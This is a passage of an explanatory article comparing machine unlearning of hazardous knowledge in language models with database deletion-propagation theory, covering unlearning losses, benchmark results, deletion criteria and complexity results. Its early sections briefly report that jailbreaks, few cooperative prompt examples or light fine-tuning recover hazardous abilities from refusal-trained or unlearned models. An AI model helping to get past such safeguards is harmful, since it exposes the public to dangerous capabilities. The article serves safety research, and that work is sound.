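# Minimizing collateral damage when removing hazardous knowledge from language models: what database deletion theory shows

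## What are unlearning and deletion propagation?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove chosen knowledge or abilities. Much of the early work responded to privacy laws that let people demand that a company erase their data. Researchers have since applied it to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, partly for safety. A developer may want a model to lose knowledge that helps people cause serious harm but keep the ordinary science related to it.

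Deletion propagation is an older problem from database theory. A database stores facts, and a query derives further results from them. The problem is to choose which stored facts to delete so that one unwanted result disappears and as little else as possible disappears with it.

Both problems involve removing one thing from a connected body of knowledge while limiting the damage. For many kinds of query, database theorists have proved whether the best deletion is easy or hard to find. Unlearning has few comparable results. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) write in *Forget What Comes Next* that formal guarantees for language models "remain elusive". Researchers therefore mostly try a method and measure what happens.

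### Why remove knowledge when a model can refuse?

The usual safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of declining harmful requests. This changes the model's knowledge much less than its outputs. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites a finding by Du and colleagues that where a model stores facts stays largely the same through post-training, the later phase that shapes how it responds and what it refuses. The internal directions associated with refusal change substantially in that phase. An attacker who gets around the refusal (a "jailbreak") can therefore still reach the hazardous knowledge.

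Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, based their case for unlearning on this weakness, arguing that a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model does not have. In a small test with one biosecurity question and one cybersecurity question, they used an automated attack that searches step by step for a prompt that makes the model comply. The attack succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, while the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

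Two questions are weak evidence, and later audits have found worse results. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) lists several audits in which unlearned models showed hazardous abilities again after a jailbreak, a few cooperative examples in the prompt, or light fine-tuning (a little further training on a small set of examples). The argument for removal depends on how well the removal works.

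A developer could also keep hazardous text out of the training data. The developer would have to decide this before an expensive training run, and Li and colleagues point out that users who can fine-tune the model may add the knowledge later.

All of these options are difficult because much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning that the same facts serve both legitimate and harmful work. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) give the example of vaccine development, which draws on facts an attacker could also use. Hazardous and benign questions in such a field share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so a model that learns to refuse the hazardous ones tends to refuse the benign ones too. When Lee and colleagues gave a model plain refusal training on hazardous biology, it refused 48.2% of the ordinary virology questions they asked it afterward. Li and colleagues warn that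 unlearning dual-use knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the full model to approved users such as security professionals and virologists.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now runs a two-tier arrangement like this one, but removes nothing from the public tier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as "the same underlying model". Fable is open to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the safeguards automatically send many flagged queries to less capable Claude models for an answer. The knowledge stays in the model's weights, the numbers set during training,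 and Anthropic controls who can use it.

Access control also causes collateral damage. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier version, Fable 5, by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. Dual-use work such as virology and toxicology stayed off limits. A company can at least loosen a filter later, or lift it for individual customers. But access control only works if the company keeps the weights private, because anyone running a downloaded copy of the model can leave the filter out. Refusal training and unlearning both change the weights, so their effects carry over to copies. Refusal training, however, leaves the knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak can reach it, while unlearning aims to remove it.

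### How do the main unlearning methods work?

An unlearning run starts with two sets of text. The forget set holds examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples on which it should stay unchanged. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define the ideal outcome as the model that training on $D \setminus D_F$ alone would have produced, where $D$ is the whole training data and $D_F$ is the part to forget. Retraining from scratch achieves this by definition, but it usually takes far too much compute, so practical methods adjust the finished model's weights.

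That ideal suits privacy requests, which name particular records, better than it suits hazardous knowledge, because nobody can list every sentence that contributes to a hazardous ability. Li and colleagues therefore use a sample of research papers and code from the relevant fields as the forget set, and hope the effect will generalize to the rest of the hazardous knowledge.

The retain set is also a sample, and it is hard to choose. Li and colleagues collected benign biology and computing texts for this purpose, but their method worked better with general encyclopedia text, which they used instead. Training on texts similar to the forget set risked teaching the model what it had just lost. After unlearning, scores on general biology and computer science held up, but scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. The retain set contained nothing from those two subjects,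 so the method had no examples of what to preserve in them.

Given the two sets, the methods differ in what they do to the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights by small steps that make the training text more probable, and gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set. It minimizes

$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

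where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. The trouble is that this quantity has no floor. As the probability approaches zero its logarithm heads to minus infinity, so the procedure keeps pushing hard on examples the model has already lost. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. They tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. The model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish.

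Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is their repair. It replaces the loss with

$$L_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_{ref}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Write $r$ for the ratio inside the brackets. Differentiating shows that NPO takes the same steps as gradient ascent, with each example's push multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r = 1$ and the multiplier is 1, so the two methods begin identically. With $\beta = 1$, once an example's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value the multiplier is about 0.18, and at a hundredth it is about 0.02. NPO eases off as the forgetting proceeds. Zhang and colleagues prove that it moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly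 than gradient ascent. Together with a loss term for the retain set, it gave the first reasonable results on forgetting half of the TOFU authors, where earlier methods had struggled with a tenth.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the inside of the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which it passes on to the next. RMU picks one layer and pushes the representations of forget-set text toward a single fixed random vector. At the same time it penalizes any change in the representations of retain-set text:

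$$L_{RMU}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\right\|^2 .$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the representation of text $x$, $\theta_0$ is the original weights, $u$ is the random direction, $c$ sets how far to push, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the retain set $D_R$ gets. Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate the effect with an invented person whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If the representations of both facts reach the same vector, the later layers receive the same input for both parents, so the model has to answer questions about their jobs alike, perhaps with the same wrong occupation or no answer.

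NPO and RMU both have effects beyond the forget set. Lee and colleagues applied NPO, RMU and plain refusal training to the same 14-billion-parameter model and tested it on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and on ordinary questions from biology, virology and non-scientific subjects.

| Treatment | Hazardous biology, % correct | Ordinary questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 79.7 |
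| Refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 |
| NPO | 44.8 | 50.3 |

Guessing would score about 25% on the hazardous questions, which come from the WMDP test. Refusal training scores far below that because a refusal does not count as a correct answer. RMU does best in this comparison, lowering the score on hazardous questions to guessing level and the score on ordinary knowledge by seven points. That average understates the damage in virology, where the share of questions the model got right when it had to write its own answers fell from 34.3% to 24.7%, a drop of more than a quarter. Lee and colleagues are promoting a rival method and tuned all of these themselves, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. The spillover is less likely to come from those choices, since Li and colleagues also found it in virology with their own method.

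### What does it mean to delete a result from a view?

The database version of the problem has the advantage that one can write a whole instance down. A relational database stores facts in tables. Each table is a relation, and each row in it is a tuple. A standard example in this literature, which Buneman, Khanna and Tan, in *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views*, also use, has two relations. One lists which users belong to which groups, and the other lists which groups can open which files. Suppose they contain these six tuples:

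| User | Group |
|---|---|
| Ann | choir |
| Ann | garden club |
| Ben | choir |

| Group | File |
|---|---|
| choir | calendar |
| garden club | calendar |
| garden club | planting plan |

A query is an instruction for computing a new table from the stored ones. To find out who can open which file, the database needs two operations. A join combines tuples that agree on a shared column, so (Ann, choir) and (choir, calendar) combine into (Ann, choir, calendar). In this example the join yields four rows. A projection then keeps only some of the columns, here user and file, and merges any duplicates. Three results remain: (Ann, calendar), (Ann, planting plan) and (Ben, calendar). In symbols the query is

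$$Q = \Pi_{user,\,file}(UserGroup \bowtie GroupFile),$$

with $\bowtie$ for the join and $\Pi$ for the projection. Database researchers call the set of results the view, and the stored tuples the source.

Ann can open the calendar both through the choir and through the garden club. Each route is a witness, which is a minimal set of source tuples that together produce the result. The first witness for (Ann, calendar) is (Ann, choir) with (choir, calendar), and the second is (Ann, garden club) with (garden club, calendar). A result can have several witnesses because projection merges rows that arose in different ways. Join combines several tuples into one witness. Deleting any one of those tuples breaks the witness, and the result is deleted only when all its witnesses are broken.

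This reasoning relies on the query being monotone, which means that adding facts to the source never removes a result from the view. Equivalently, if $S' \subseteq S$ then $Q(S') \subseteq Q(S)$, so deleting facts never adds a result. Any query that uses only joins, projections, selections (which keep the rows that meet a condition) and unions (which pool the results of several queries) is monotone, because every witness in the smaller source is also in the larger one. Queries with negation can gain results after a deletion. For example, if Ben belongs to only one group, deleting that membership adds him to the results of the query "which users belong to no group?" Buneman and colleagues restrict their analysis to monotone queries, where the only damage a deletion can do is remove results.

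Suppose someone wants to remove (Ann, calendar) from the view. The database does not store it, so the change has to happen in the source. The view-update problem is to find a change to the source that produces the desired change in a view. It comes up constantly because people mostly use databases through views, and it seldom has a unique answer. Even in this example, there are four ways to break both witnesses with two deletions.

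| Source tuples deleted | Other results lost |
|---|---|
| (Ann, choir) and (Ann, garden club) | (Ann, planting plan) |
| (Ann, choir) and (garden club, calendar) | none |
| (choir, calendar) and (Ann, garden club) | (Ann, planting plan) and (Ben, calendar) |
| (choir, calendar) and (garden club, calendar) | (Ben, calendar) |

Each of the four rows deletes two facts, so all have the same source side effect (the number of stored facts lost). Their view side effects (the number of other results lost) range from zero to two. Deletion propagation is the task of choosing a deletion with small side effects from such a list.

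Makhija and Gatterbauer (2024), in *A Unified and Practical Approach for Generalized Deletion Propagation*, trace the problem to a 1982 paper by Umeshwar Dayal and Philip Bernstein. That paper included the idea of a "clean source", a set of source tuples whose deletion removes only the intended result. The second row of the table is an example. In 2002, Buneman and colleagues asked how much computation it takes to find a clean source, or the best available deletion when none exists. They could find almost no earlier work on the question. They concluded that the task is easy for some combinations of query operations and NP-hard for the others.

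### What does it mean for a deletion problem to be hard?

With two witnesses of two tuples each, there are four combinations to compare. With 30 such witnesses that share no tuples, there are $2^{30}$, more than a billion. Checking a single combination is quick, since it only requires deleting the tuples and rerunning the query. Because there can be so many combinations, theorists ask whether some method can avoid checking them all.

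A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Computer scientists roughly equate this with being practical. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would give polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one. To prove a new problem NP-hard, a theorist shows how to translate every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one, so that solving the new problem would also solve the known one.

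NP-hardness describes the worst case. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly on every input, but many inputs may still be easy. Makhija and Gatterbauer point out that worst-case analysis of deletion problems can be too pessimistic about how algorithms perform on real data.

When the exact optimum is too hard to compute, one can settle for a solution with a proven limit on how much worse it is. An algorithm has approximation factor $\alpha$ if it runs in polynomial time and, on every input, including adversarial ones, keeps the quantity being minimized to at most $\alpha$ times its lowest possible value. For example, if the best solution deletes ten facts, an algorithm with factor 3 deletes at most thirty.

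The input to a deletion problem consists of a query and the data. In practice, the data are far larger than the query. A query may fit on one line while the tables it runs on hold millions of rows. Data complexity therefore measures how the work grows with the data when the query is fixed.

By this measure, the small query about users and files is already hard. Buneman and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given user-file pair has a clean source is NP-hard, even for this one fixed query over two two-column relations. Since the query is so simple, the difficulty comes from the way many facts overlap in what they support. The same paper's result for queries that combine joins with unions is weaker. Its proof builds a longer query for each larger instance, so it doesn't settle whether the problem is hard when the query stays fixed and only the data grow.

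### How might the two problems correspond?

The proposed correspondence treats the facts a language model has stored as the source, the rules of inference as the query, and whatever someone can infer from those facts with the model's help as the view. The hazardous conclusion is the target, the result to be deleted. Unlearning then means breaking every witness for that conclusion while sparing as many other conclusions as possible. No published work appears to apply deletion propagation by name to hazardous capabilities, so this correspondence is an inference from one field to another. It also assumes that a model holds separate facts that a developer could delete one at a time, whereas gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all adjust weights that many facts share.

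## Should collateral damage be counted in facts deleted or in conclusions lost?

In the choir and garden club example, each of the four deletions removed two stored facts, but the number of other results lost ranged from zero to two. Counting deleted facts therefore gives no reason to prefer any of the four, while counting lost results favors the deletion that loses no other results. Database theorists treat minimizing deleted facts and minimizing lost results as separate optimization problems, which can have different answers.

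### How do the two criteria differ?

Let $S$ be the source, $Q$ a monotone query and $t$ a result in $Q(S)$ that has to go. A set of source facts $T \subseteq S$ is a working deletion if

$$t \notin Q(S \setminus T).$$

Buneman and colleagues define two ways to choose among the working deletions. The source criterion minimizes the source side effect,

$$\min_T |T|,$$

whatever happens to the rest of the view. The view criterion minimizes the view side effect,

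$$\min_T \left|\,Q(S) \setminus \left(Q(S \setminus T) \cup \{t\}\right)\right|,$$

however many facts that takes. Deleting a clean source makes this second quantity zero, so the deletion is side-effect-free: $Q(S \setminus T) = Q(S) \setminus \{t\}$.

Makhija and Gatterbauer point out that the source criterion is a special case of counting lost results. An identity query returns a stored table unchanged, so if we count losses in the results of the identity queries, each deleted fact is one lost result and the total is $|T|$. Choosing between the criteria therefore means choosing which results to count.

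In *Query-Answer Causality in Databases*, Salimi and Bertossi (2015) distinguish a minimal deletion from a minimum one. A working deletion is minimal if no proper part of it works, and minimum if no other working deletion removes fewer facts. Every minimum deletion is minimal, but a minimal deletion can be much larger than the minimum.

Under either criterion, one only needs to search the minimal deletions. Suppose a working deletion includes a fact that need not be deleted. Restoring that fact reduces $|T|$ by one. Because the query is monotone, restoring it cannot remove any result from the view, so the number of lost results cannot rise.

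Some work on language models requires only that the set of deleted facts be minimal. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can lose a fact together with enough of the facts that imply it. Removing any minimal set counts as success, and for more than half of the facts in the test data, the researchers found between 6 and 17 such sets. The accuracy score covers only the facts outside the minimal set that the method came closest to removing, so a method that removes exactly a minimal set of ten facts scores as well as one that removes exactly a minimal set of three. The score penalizes needless deletions, but it doesn't compare minimal sets by the number of facts deleted or conclusions lost.

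### What does each deletion cost in a worked example?

Suppose a small company stores these seven facts about who can read which files:

| User | Group |
|---|---|
| Ann | g1 |
| Ann | g2 |
| Bob | g1 |

| Group | File |
|---|---|
| g1 | payroll |
| g1 | notes |
| g2 | payroll |
| g2 | plan |

As before, the query joins the two tables on the group and keeps the user and the file. It gives five results: Ann can read payroll, notes and plan, and Bob can read payroll and notes. The target is (Ann, payroll). It has two witnesses, one through g1 and one through g2, each with two facts. Breaking both witnesses requires deleting one fact from each, so there are four minimal deletions.

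| Facts deleted | Other results lost | Number lost |
|---|---|---|
| (Ann, g1) and (Ann, g2) | (Ann, notes), (Ann, plan) | 2 |
| (Ann, g1) and (g2, payroll) | (Ann, notes) | 1 |
| (g1, payroll) and (Ann, g2) | (Bob, payroll), (Ann, plan) | 2 |
| (g1, payroll) and (g2, payroll) | (Bob, payroll) | 1 |

No deletion is free of side effects. Breaking the witness through g1 requires deleting either Ann's membership of g1, which is her only route to the notes, or g1's access to payroll, which is Bob's only route to payroll.

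All four deletions have the same size because of how this query is structured. Each witness for a given user and file goes through a different group, so no stored fact belongs to two witnesses for the same target. Every minimal deletion therefore removes exactly one fact per witness, and all minimal deletions for a target tie on the source criterion, however large the tables grow.

Adding a group g3 that contains Ann and can read the notes puts two more facts into the source, (Ann, g3) and (g3, notes). The view stays the same because Ann could already read the notes, but (Ann, notes) now has a second witness. Deleting (Ann, g1) and (g2, payroll) therefore removes only the target, since Ann can still read the notes through g3 and Bob keeps all his access. The four deletions now remove 1, 0, 2 and 1 results besides the target.

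Redundancy in the results worth keeping reduced the collateral damage from the removal, but redundancy in the target increases it. If g3 could also read payroll, the target would have a third witness, and every working deletion would have to remove at least three facts.

### Can the smallest deletion do more damage?

With a query over three tables, one fact can belong to several witnesses for the same target, and the two criteria can then disagree outright. Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2015), in *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility*, give a small example with three tables. Table $R$ has the columns $x$ and $y$, table $S$ has $y$, $z$ and $w$, and table $T$ has $w$ and $u$. The query joins all three and keeps only the first and last columns:

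$$\Pi_{x,\,u}(R \bowtie S \bowtie T).$$

A pair $(x, u)$ is therefore a result whenever a tuple of $R$ shares a value $y$ with a tuple of $S$, and that tuple of $S$ shares a value $w$ with a tuple of $T$. The view contains a target $v_1$ and another result $v_2$.

Every witness for $v_1$ uses the same tuple of $T$, called $t_1$, so deleting $t_1$ is enough to remove $v_1$, and the source side effect is one. But $v_2$ also depends on $t_1$ and disappears with it. The alternative is to delete two tuples of $R$, called $r_1$ and $r_2$. Every witness for $v_1$ uses one of these, while $v_2$ has a witness that uses neither, so deleting both removes $v_1$ and no other result. The optimal deletion is therefore $\{t_1\}$ under the source criterion and $\{r_1, r_2\}$ under the view criterion.

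Deleting the fewest facts can lose arbitrarily many more conclusions than necessary. Suppose someone wants to hide that a surprise party falls on a Saturday. The stored facts include bookings for the cake, the hall and the band, all on the 14th. Any one of these bookings reveals the day of the party, but only when combined with a fourth fact, that the 14th is a Saturday. Deleting that calendar fact is enough to hide the day, but it also removes the weekday of every other appointment on the 14th. Deleting the three bookings instead may lose nothing else that anyone wanted to know. The source criterion, which counts deleted facts, still selects the calendar fact even if there are a hundred other appointments on that day.

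### Which criterion fits hazardous knowledge?

A student or a doctor who uses a model cares about what they can work out with its help, which corresponds to the view. Users lose very little if a developer removes thirty obscure facts that nobody needs for anything harmless. They may lose a great deal if the developer removes one basic principle of biology because a hazardous conclusion depends on it. The number of conclusions lost reflects this difference better than the number of facts deleted.

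An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) can be adapted to make the same point about stored beliefs. Two people believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. The first holds these as two separate beliefs. The second holds the belief about the party and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. If the belief about the party is removed from both, the first person still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, but the second no longer has any reason to. The source side effect is one in both cases, while the view side effect is zero for the first person and one for the second. Both would have given the same answers before the removal, so a developer could not predict the damage to a model from its answers alone.

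The view criterion is hard to apply mainly because someone has to specify the view. In a database, the query specifies it, and the computer can list every result. Nobody has such a list for a language model. It would have to include every useful conclusion that people might draw from the model's knowledge, including those nobody has thought of yet. Losing a conclusion that isn't on the list would not count as damage. Li and colleagues' retain set, which left out virology and computer security, is a practical example of this problem.

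Counting every logical consequence does not work either, because there are infinitely many and almost none of them matter. Anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, for example, must also accept that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it. For this reason, some theories of belief change work on a belief base, the set of beliefs a person holds independently, and treat derived beliefs as not worth keeping for their own sake. One method for belief bases, kernel contraction, removes at least one belief from every minimal set that implies the unwanted one, just as a deletion has to break every witness. But disregarding derived beliefs suits language models poorly, because people want derived conclusions from them. A correct diagnosis, for example, may be worth more than any of the facts behind it.

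The source criterion requires only the witnesses for the target, not a list of things worth keeping, and it keeps the number of deleted facts small. That is a reasonable precaution when the consequences are unknown, because each extra deletion could break something nobody listed. The precaution matters more with current unlearning methods, which also damage knowledge outside the forget set, and a longer forget set may spread that damage further. This is an inference from how the methods behave, and it could be wrong, since three isolated facts may be easier to remove from a model than one that it uses everywhere.

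On balance, the view criterion states the goal better, and the source criterion is a fallback for the part of the view that nobody can write down. Makhija and Gatterbauer propose a framework that allows both at once. The user can delete results from one view, count the side effects in others, and require that certain results survive. Their example is an airline that wants to cut its costs by at least 2% while disconnecting as few pairs of cities as possible and keeping all its most popular connections. A developer could in principle set up hazard removal the same way, by listing a few conclusions that must survive, counting losses on a broad sample of others, and adding a small penalty for each fact deleted.

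Makhija and Gatterbauer also warn that deleting from several views one at a time can cause more side effects than deleting from all of them together. The same is true of several targets in one view, which matters because a hazardous ability usually involves more than one conclusion. Suppose, in the example without g3, that neither Ann nor Bob should read payroll. Deleting (g1, payroll) and (g2, payroll) removes both results and nothing else. But a developer who dealt with Ann first might delete (Ann, g1) and (g2, payroll), which looks just as good when only Ann is considered. Removing Bob's access would then require a third deletion, and Ann would have lost the notes unnecessarily.

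### How much is each lost conclusion worth?

Both criteria, as defined so far, treat every loss as equal. The usual remedy is to give each result $v$ a weight $w(v)$ and to minimize the total weight of what disappears:

$$\min_T \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{lost}(T)} w(v),$$

where $\text{lost}(T)$ is the set of results other than the target that $T$ removes. Cai, Miao and Li (2019), in *Deletion Propagation for Multiple Key Preserving Conjunctive Queries*, use weights of this kind to represent the user's preferences.

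Some deletions can be compared without weighting the lost conclusions by value. In the table for Ann and Bob, deleting both of Ann's memberships makes her lose access to the notes and the plan, while deleting (Ann, g1) and (g2, payroll) makes her lose only the notes. The second loss is part of the first, so it is never worse, whatever the plan is worth. The same reasoning rules out deleting (g1, payroll) and (Ann, g2). The remaining choice depends on whether Ann's access to the notes matters more than Bob's access to payroll. If Bob pays the salaries, his access clearly matters more, but the two losses tie in an unweighted count. A model developer, too, would need to compare values only where neither loss contains the other.

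Source facts can be weighted too, as Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) do for language models in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. They search for chains of facts from which the model could reconstruct a target, then choose the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain they found. A fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, adjusted to match how often the model is right. Removing one fact with weight 0.95 adds more to the total than removing two with weight 0.4 each, so the method may delete more facts than the plain source criterion would.

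One can measure confidence by asking the model questions, but it is a doubtful measure of value because it reflects how firmly the model holds a fact, not how much else depends on that fact. If a model held all four facts about the party with confidence 0.9, deleting the calendar fact would count as a loss of 0.9, and deleting the three bookings as a loss of 2.7. The method would therefore delete the calendar fact, even though this would also damage every other appointment that day.

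Peter Gärdenfors proposed a ranking closer to usefulness, which he called epistemic entrenchment. People who must give something up should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, so a law of nature normally outlasts a single observation. Rott's *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* shows that when two beliefs together contradict new information, a person who follows the standard theories may drop the higher-ranked belief and keep the lower-ranked one. In his example, the higher-ranked belief has to go because it is also the weakest member of another set that contradicts the new information. The lower-ranked belief comes back because it follows from other beliefs that remain. Ann's access to the notes survived in much the same way once g3 existed. Weights are therefore safe only when one considers all the witnesses together and checks what the remaining facts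 still support.

Giving a fact infinite weight protects it from deletion. Salimi and Bertossi consider a database of authors, journals and topics in which the journal table is known to be reliable, so only facts about authors may be deleted. Database papers call protected facts "exogenous." A developer might protect basic biology in this way. But if every fact in some witness for the hazardous conclusion is protected, no permitted deletion can remove that conclusion.

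Both criteria also assume that the target must be removed, however much else is lost. Cai and colleagues define a "balanced" version for cases where full removal would do too much damage. It minimizes the number of bad results left in place plus the number of good results lost. With equal weights, removing Ann's access to payroll in the original example scores the same as leaving it alone, since the first loses one good result and the second leaves one bad result. A developer who used this version for hazardous knowledge would have to decide how many harmless conclusions to give up to remove one dangerous conclusion. Giving the target more weight than everything else combined restores the original requirement, provided that a working deletion exists.

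## When is the smallest set of deletions easy to find?

The source criterion is to make the fewest deletions, and applying it requires only the target's witnesses. Even so, finding the smallest set of deletions is easy for some queries and NP-hard for others. For queries that use no table twice, theorists know exactly which are easy and which are NP-hard.

### Why is this a hitting-set problem?

A deletion works if it takes at least one fact from every witness. If the witnesses are $W_1, \dots, W_m$, the task is

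$$\min_T |T| \quad \text{such that} \quad T \cap W_i \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } i.$$

A set $T$ with this property is a hitting set. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard, even when every witness has only two facts.

*Resilience for Regular Path Queries* (Amarilli, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2024) simplifies such problems with two rules. If every witness that contains fact $f$ also contains fact $g$, one can ignore $f$ as a candidate for deletion, because deleting $g$ breaks every witness that deleting $f$ would. If one witness contains all the facts of another, one can ignore the larger witness, because breaking the smaller one breaks both. In the surprise-party example, each witness consists of one booking and the calendar fact. The first rule eliminates all three bookings as candidates, so the smallest deletion is the calendar fact.

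Neither rule helps with the three witnesses $\{f, g\}$, $\{g, h\}$ and $\{h, f\}$, because no witness contains another and no fact appears in every witness that contains another fact. This case is easy to solve by hand and needs two deletions, but thousands of witnesses can overlap in the same way, and no known method solves all such cases quickly.

But a particular query can produce only certain patterns of overlap. The problem is easy for that query if it is easy for all of those patterns.

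### Which query operations make it hard?

Buneman and colleagues sorted queries by the operations they use.

| Operations | Witnesses for one result | Smallest deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, projection, union | Any number, with one fact each | Easy: delete all of these facts |
| Selection, join | One, with several facts | Easy: delete any one of them |
| Projection and join | Many, with several facts each | NP-hard in general |
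| Join and union | Many, with several facts each | NP-hard in general |

The proofs of the two hard cases translate hitting set into deletion problems. For joins and unions, each element gets its own one-row table. For each set, a query joins the tables of that set's elements, and a union combines these queries. The tables are built so that every join returns the same result, which therefore has one witness per set. Removing that result with the fewest row deletions means choosing the fewest elements that include at least one from every set.

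The translation for projections and joins uses a main table with one row per set and one column for each of the $n$ elements. In each row, a column holds its element's name if the set contains that element and a dummy value if not. Each element also has a smaller table, with one row that matches its name and $n$ rows that match the dummy value. Joining all the tables and projecting onto a constant column gives a single result. Deleting the one row that matches an element's name breaks every witness for the sets that contain the element. Breaking a set's witnesses through a dummy value takes $n$ deletions, so it never reduces the total number of deletions.

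These translations also carry over a limit on approximation. A greedy algorithm for hitting set, which repeatedly picks the element that hits the most remaining sets, has an approximation factor that grows logarithmically with the instance's size. No polynomial-time algorithm can have a factor that grows more slowly, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm that is only slightly slower than polynomial.

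Both translations need a longer query for each larger instance. When the query is fixed and joins $k$ tables, no witness has more than $k$ facts. An algorithm that repeatedly picks an unbroken witness and deletes all its facts, until every witness is broken, therefore deletes at most $k$ times the minimum number of facts. This means the logarithmic limit does not apply to a fixed query. Some fixed queries that combine projection and join are trivial. For the query about users and files, the minimum is the number of witnesses. A finer classification has to consider how the tables in a query share columns.

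### What is resilience?

Freire and colleagues built such a classification in 2015 by studying queries whose answer is only true or false. The resilience of a true query $q$ on a database $D$ is the smallest number of facts whose deletion makes it false:

$$\rho(q, D) = \min\{\,|T| : T \subseteq D,\ q \text{ is false on } D \setminus T\,\}.$$

High resilience means that the answer is robust against errors in the data, which is one reason to compute it.

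Fixing the target's values in advance turns any instance of the source criterion into a resilience problem. For the target (Ann, payroll), we keep only Ann's rows in the first table and only the payroll rows in the second. The query is then whether any group appears in both. In the original example, g1 and g2 both do, so the resilience is 2, the same as the size of the smallest deletion. This conversion changes neither the witnesses nor the number of deletions, so any result about resilience also applies to the source criterion.

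### How does a minimum cut solve chain-shaped queries?

In the usual notation, $R(x, y)$ stands for a row of table $R$ with the values $x$ and $y$, and a variable that appears twice must take the same value both times. Each such expression in a query is an atom. The query

$$A(x),\ R(x, y),\ S(y, z)$$

is true if some active user $x$ belongs to a group $y$ that can open some file $z$. Suppose a club wants to make it false, so that no active user can open any file. The pattern of the facts below comes from Freire and colleagues, with names added.

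| Table | Facts |
|---|---|
| $A$: active users | Ann; Ben; Cat |
| $R$: memberships | (Ann, choir); (Ann, garden club); (Ben, garden club); (Cat, chess club) |
| $S$: file access | (choir, calendar); (choir, songbook); (garden club, planting plan); (chess club, rota) |

These facts form a network with a start, a point for each user, a point for each group, and an end. Each of the eleven facts is a one-way link. A fact in $A$ links the start to a user, a fact in $R$ links a user to a group, and a fact in $S$ links a group to the end. Every path from start to end consists of three facts that agree on the user and the group, which is all they need to form a witness. Every witness is also a path, and this network has five of each.

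A cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no path from start to end, so the smallest cut is the smallest deletion. In this network, three deletions are enough: Ann's entry in the list of active users, Cat's entry in the same list, and the garden club's access to the planting plan. Two deletions cannot be enough, because three of the paths share no links:

- Ann, choir, calendar
- Ben, garden club, planting plan
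- Cat, chess club, rota

If several paths share no link, each needs its own deletion. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the size of the smallest cut equals the largest number of such paths. Algorithms can find this cut in polynomial time, and Amarilli and colleagues cite one whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. If the facts have weights, each link gets its fact's weight as its capacity, and the same algorithms find the cut with the lowest total weight.

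Buneman and colleagues had already used a network like this for chain joins, in which only neighboring tables share columns. It also works for any "linear" query that uses no table twice. A query is linear if its atoms can be ordered so that the atoms containing each variable are consecutive.

### Why is the triangle query hard?

The smallest query that defeats this method is the triangle:

$$R(x, y),\ S(y, z),\ T(z, x).$$

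For example, $R$ might list which supplier sells which part, $S$ which part goes into which project, and $T$ which project buys from which supplier. In any order of the three atoms, some variable appears in the first and last atoms but not in the middle one. In the order above, that variable is $x$, the supplier, so a path through the network could start with one supplier and end with another. Such a path is not a witness, but a cut must still break it, so the smallest cut may contain more facts than necessary.

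Freire and colleagues proved that the triangle query is NP-hard by translating 3SAT into it. An instance of 3SAT is a list of clauses such as "$v_1$ or not $v_2$ or $v_3$". The problem is to decide whether each variable can be set to true or false so that every clause holds.

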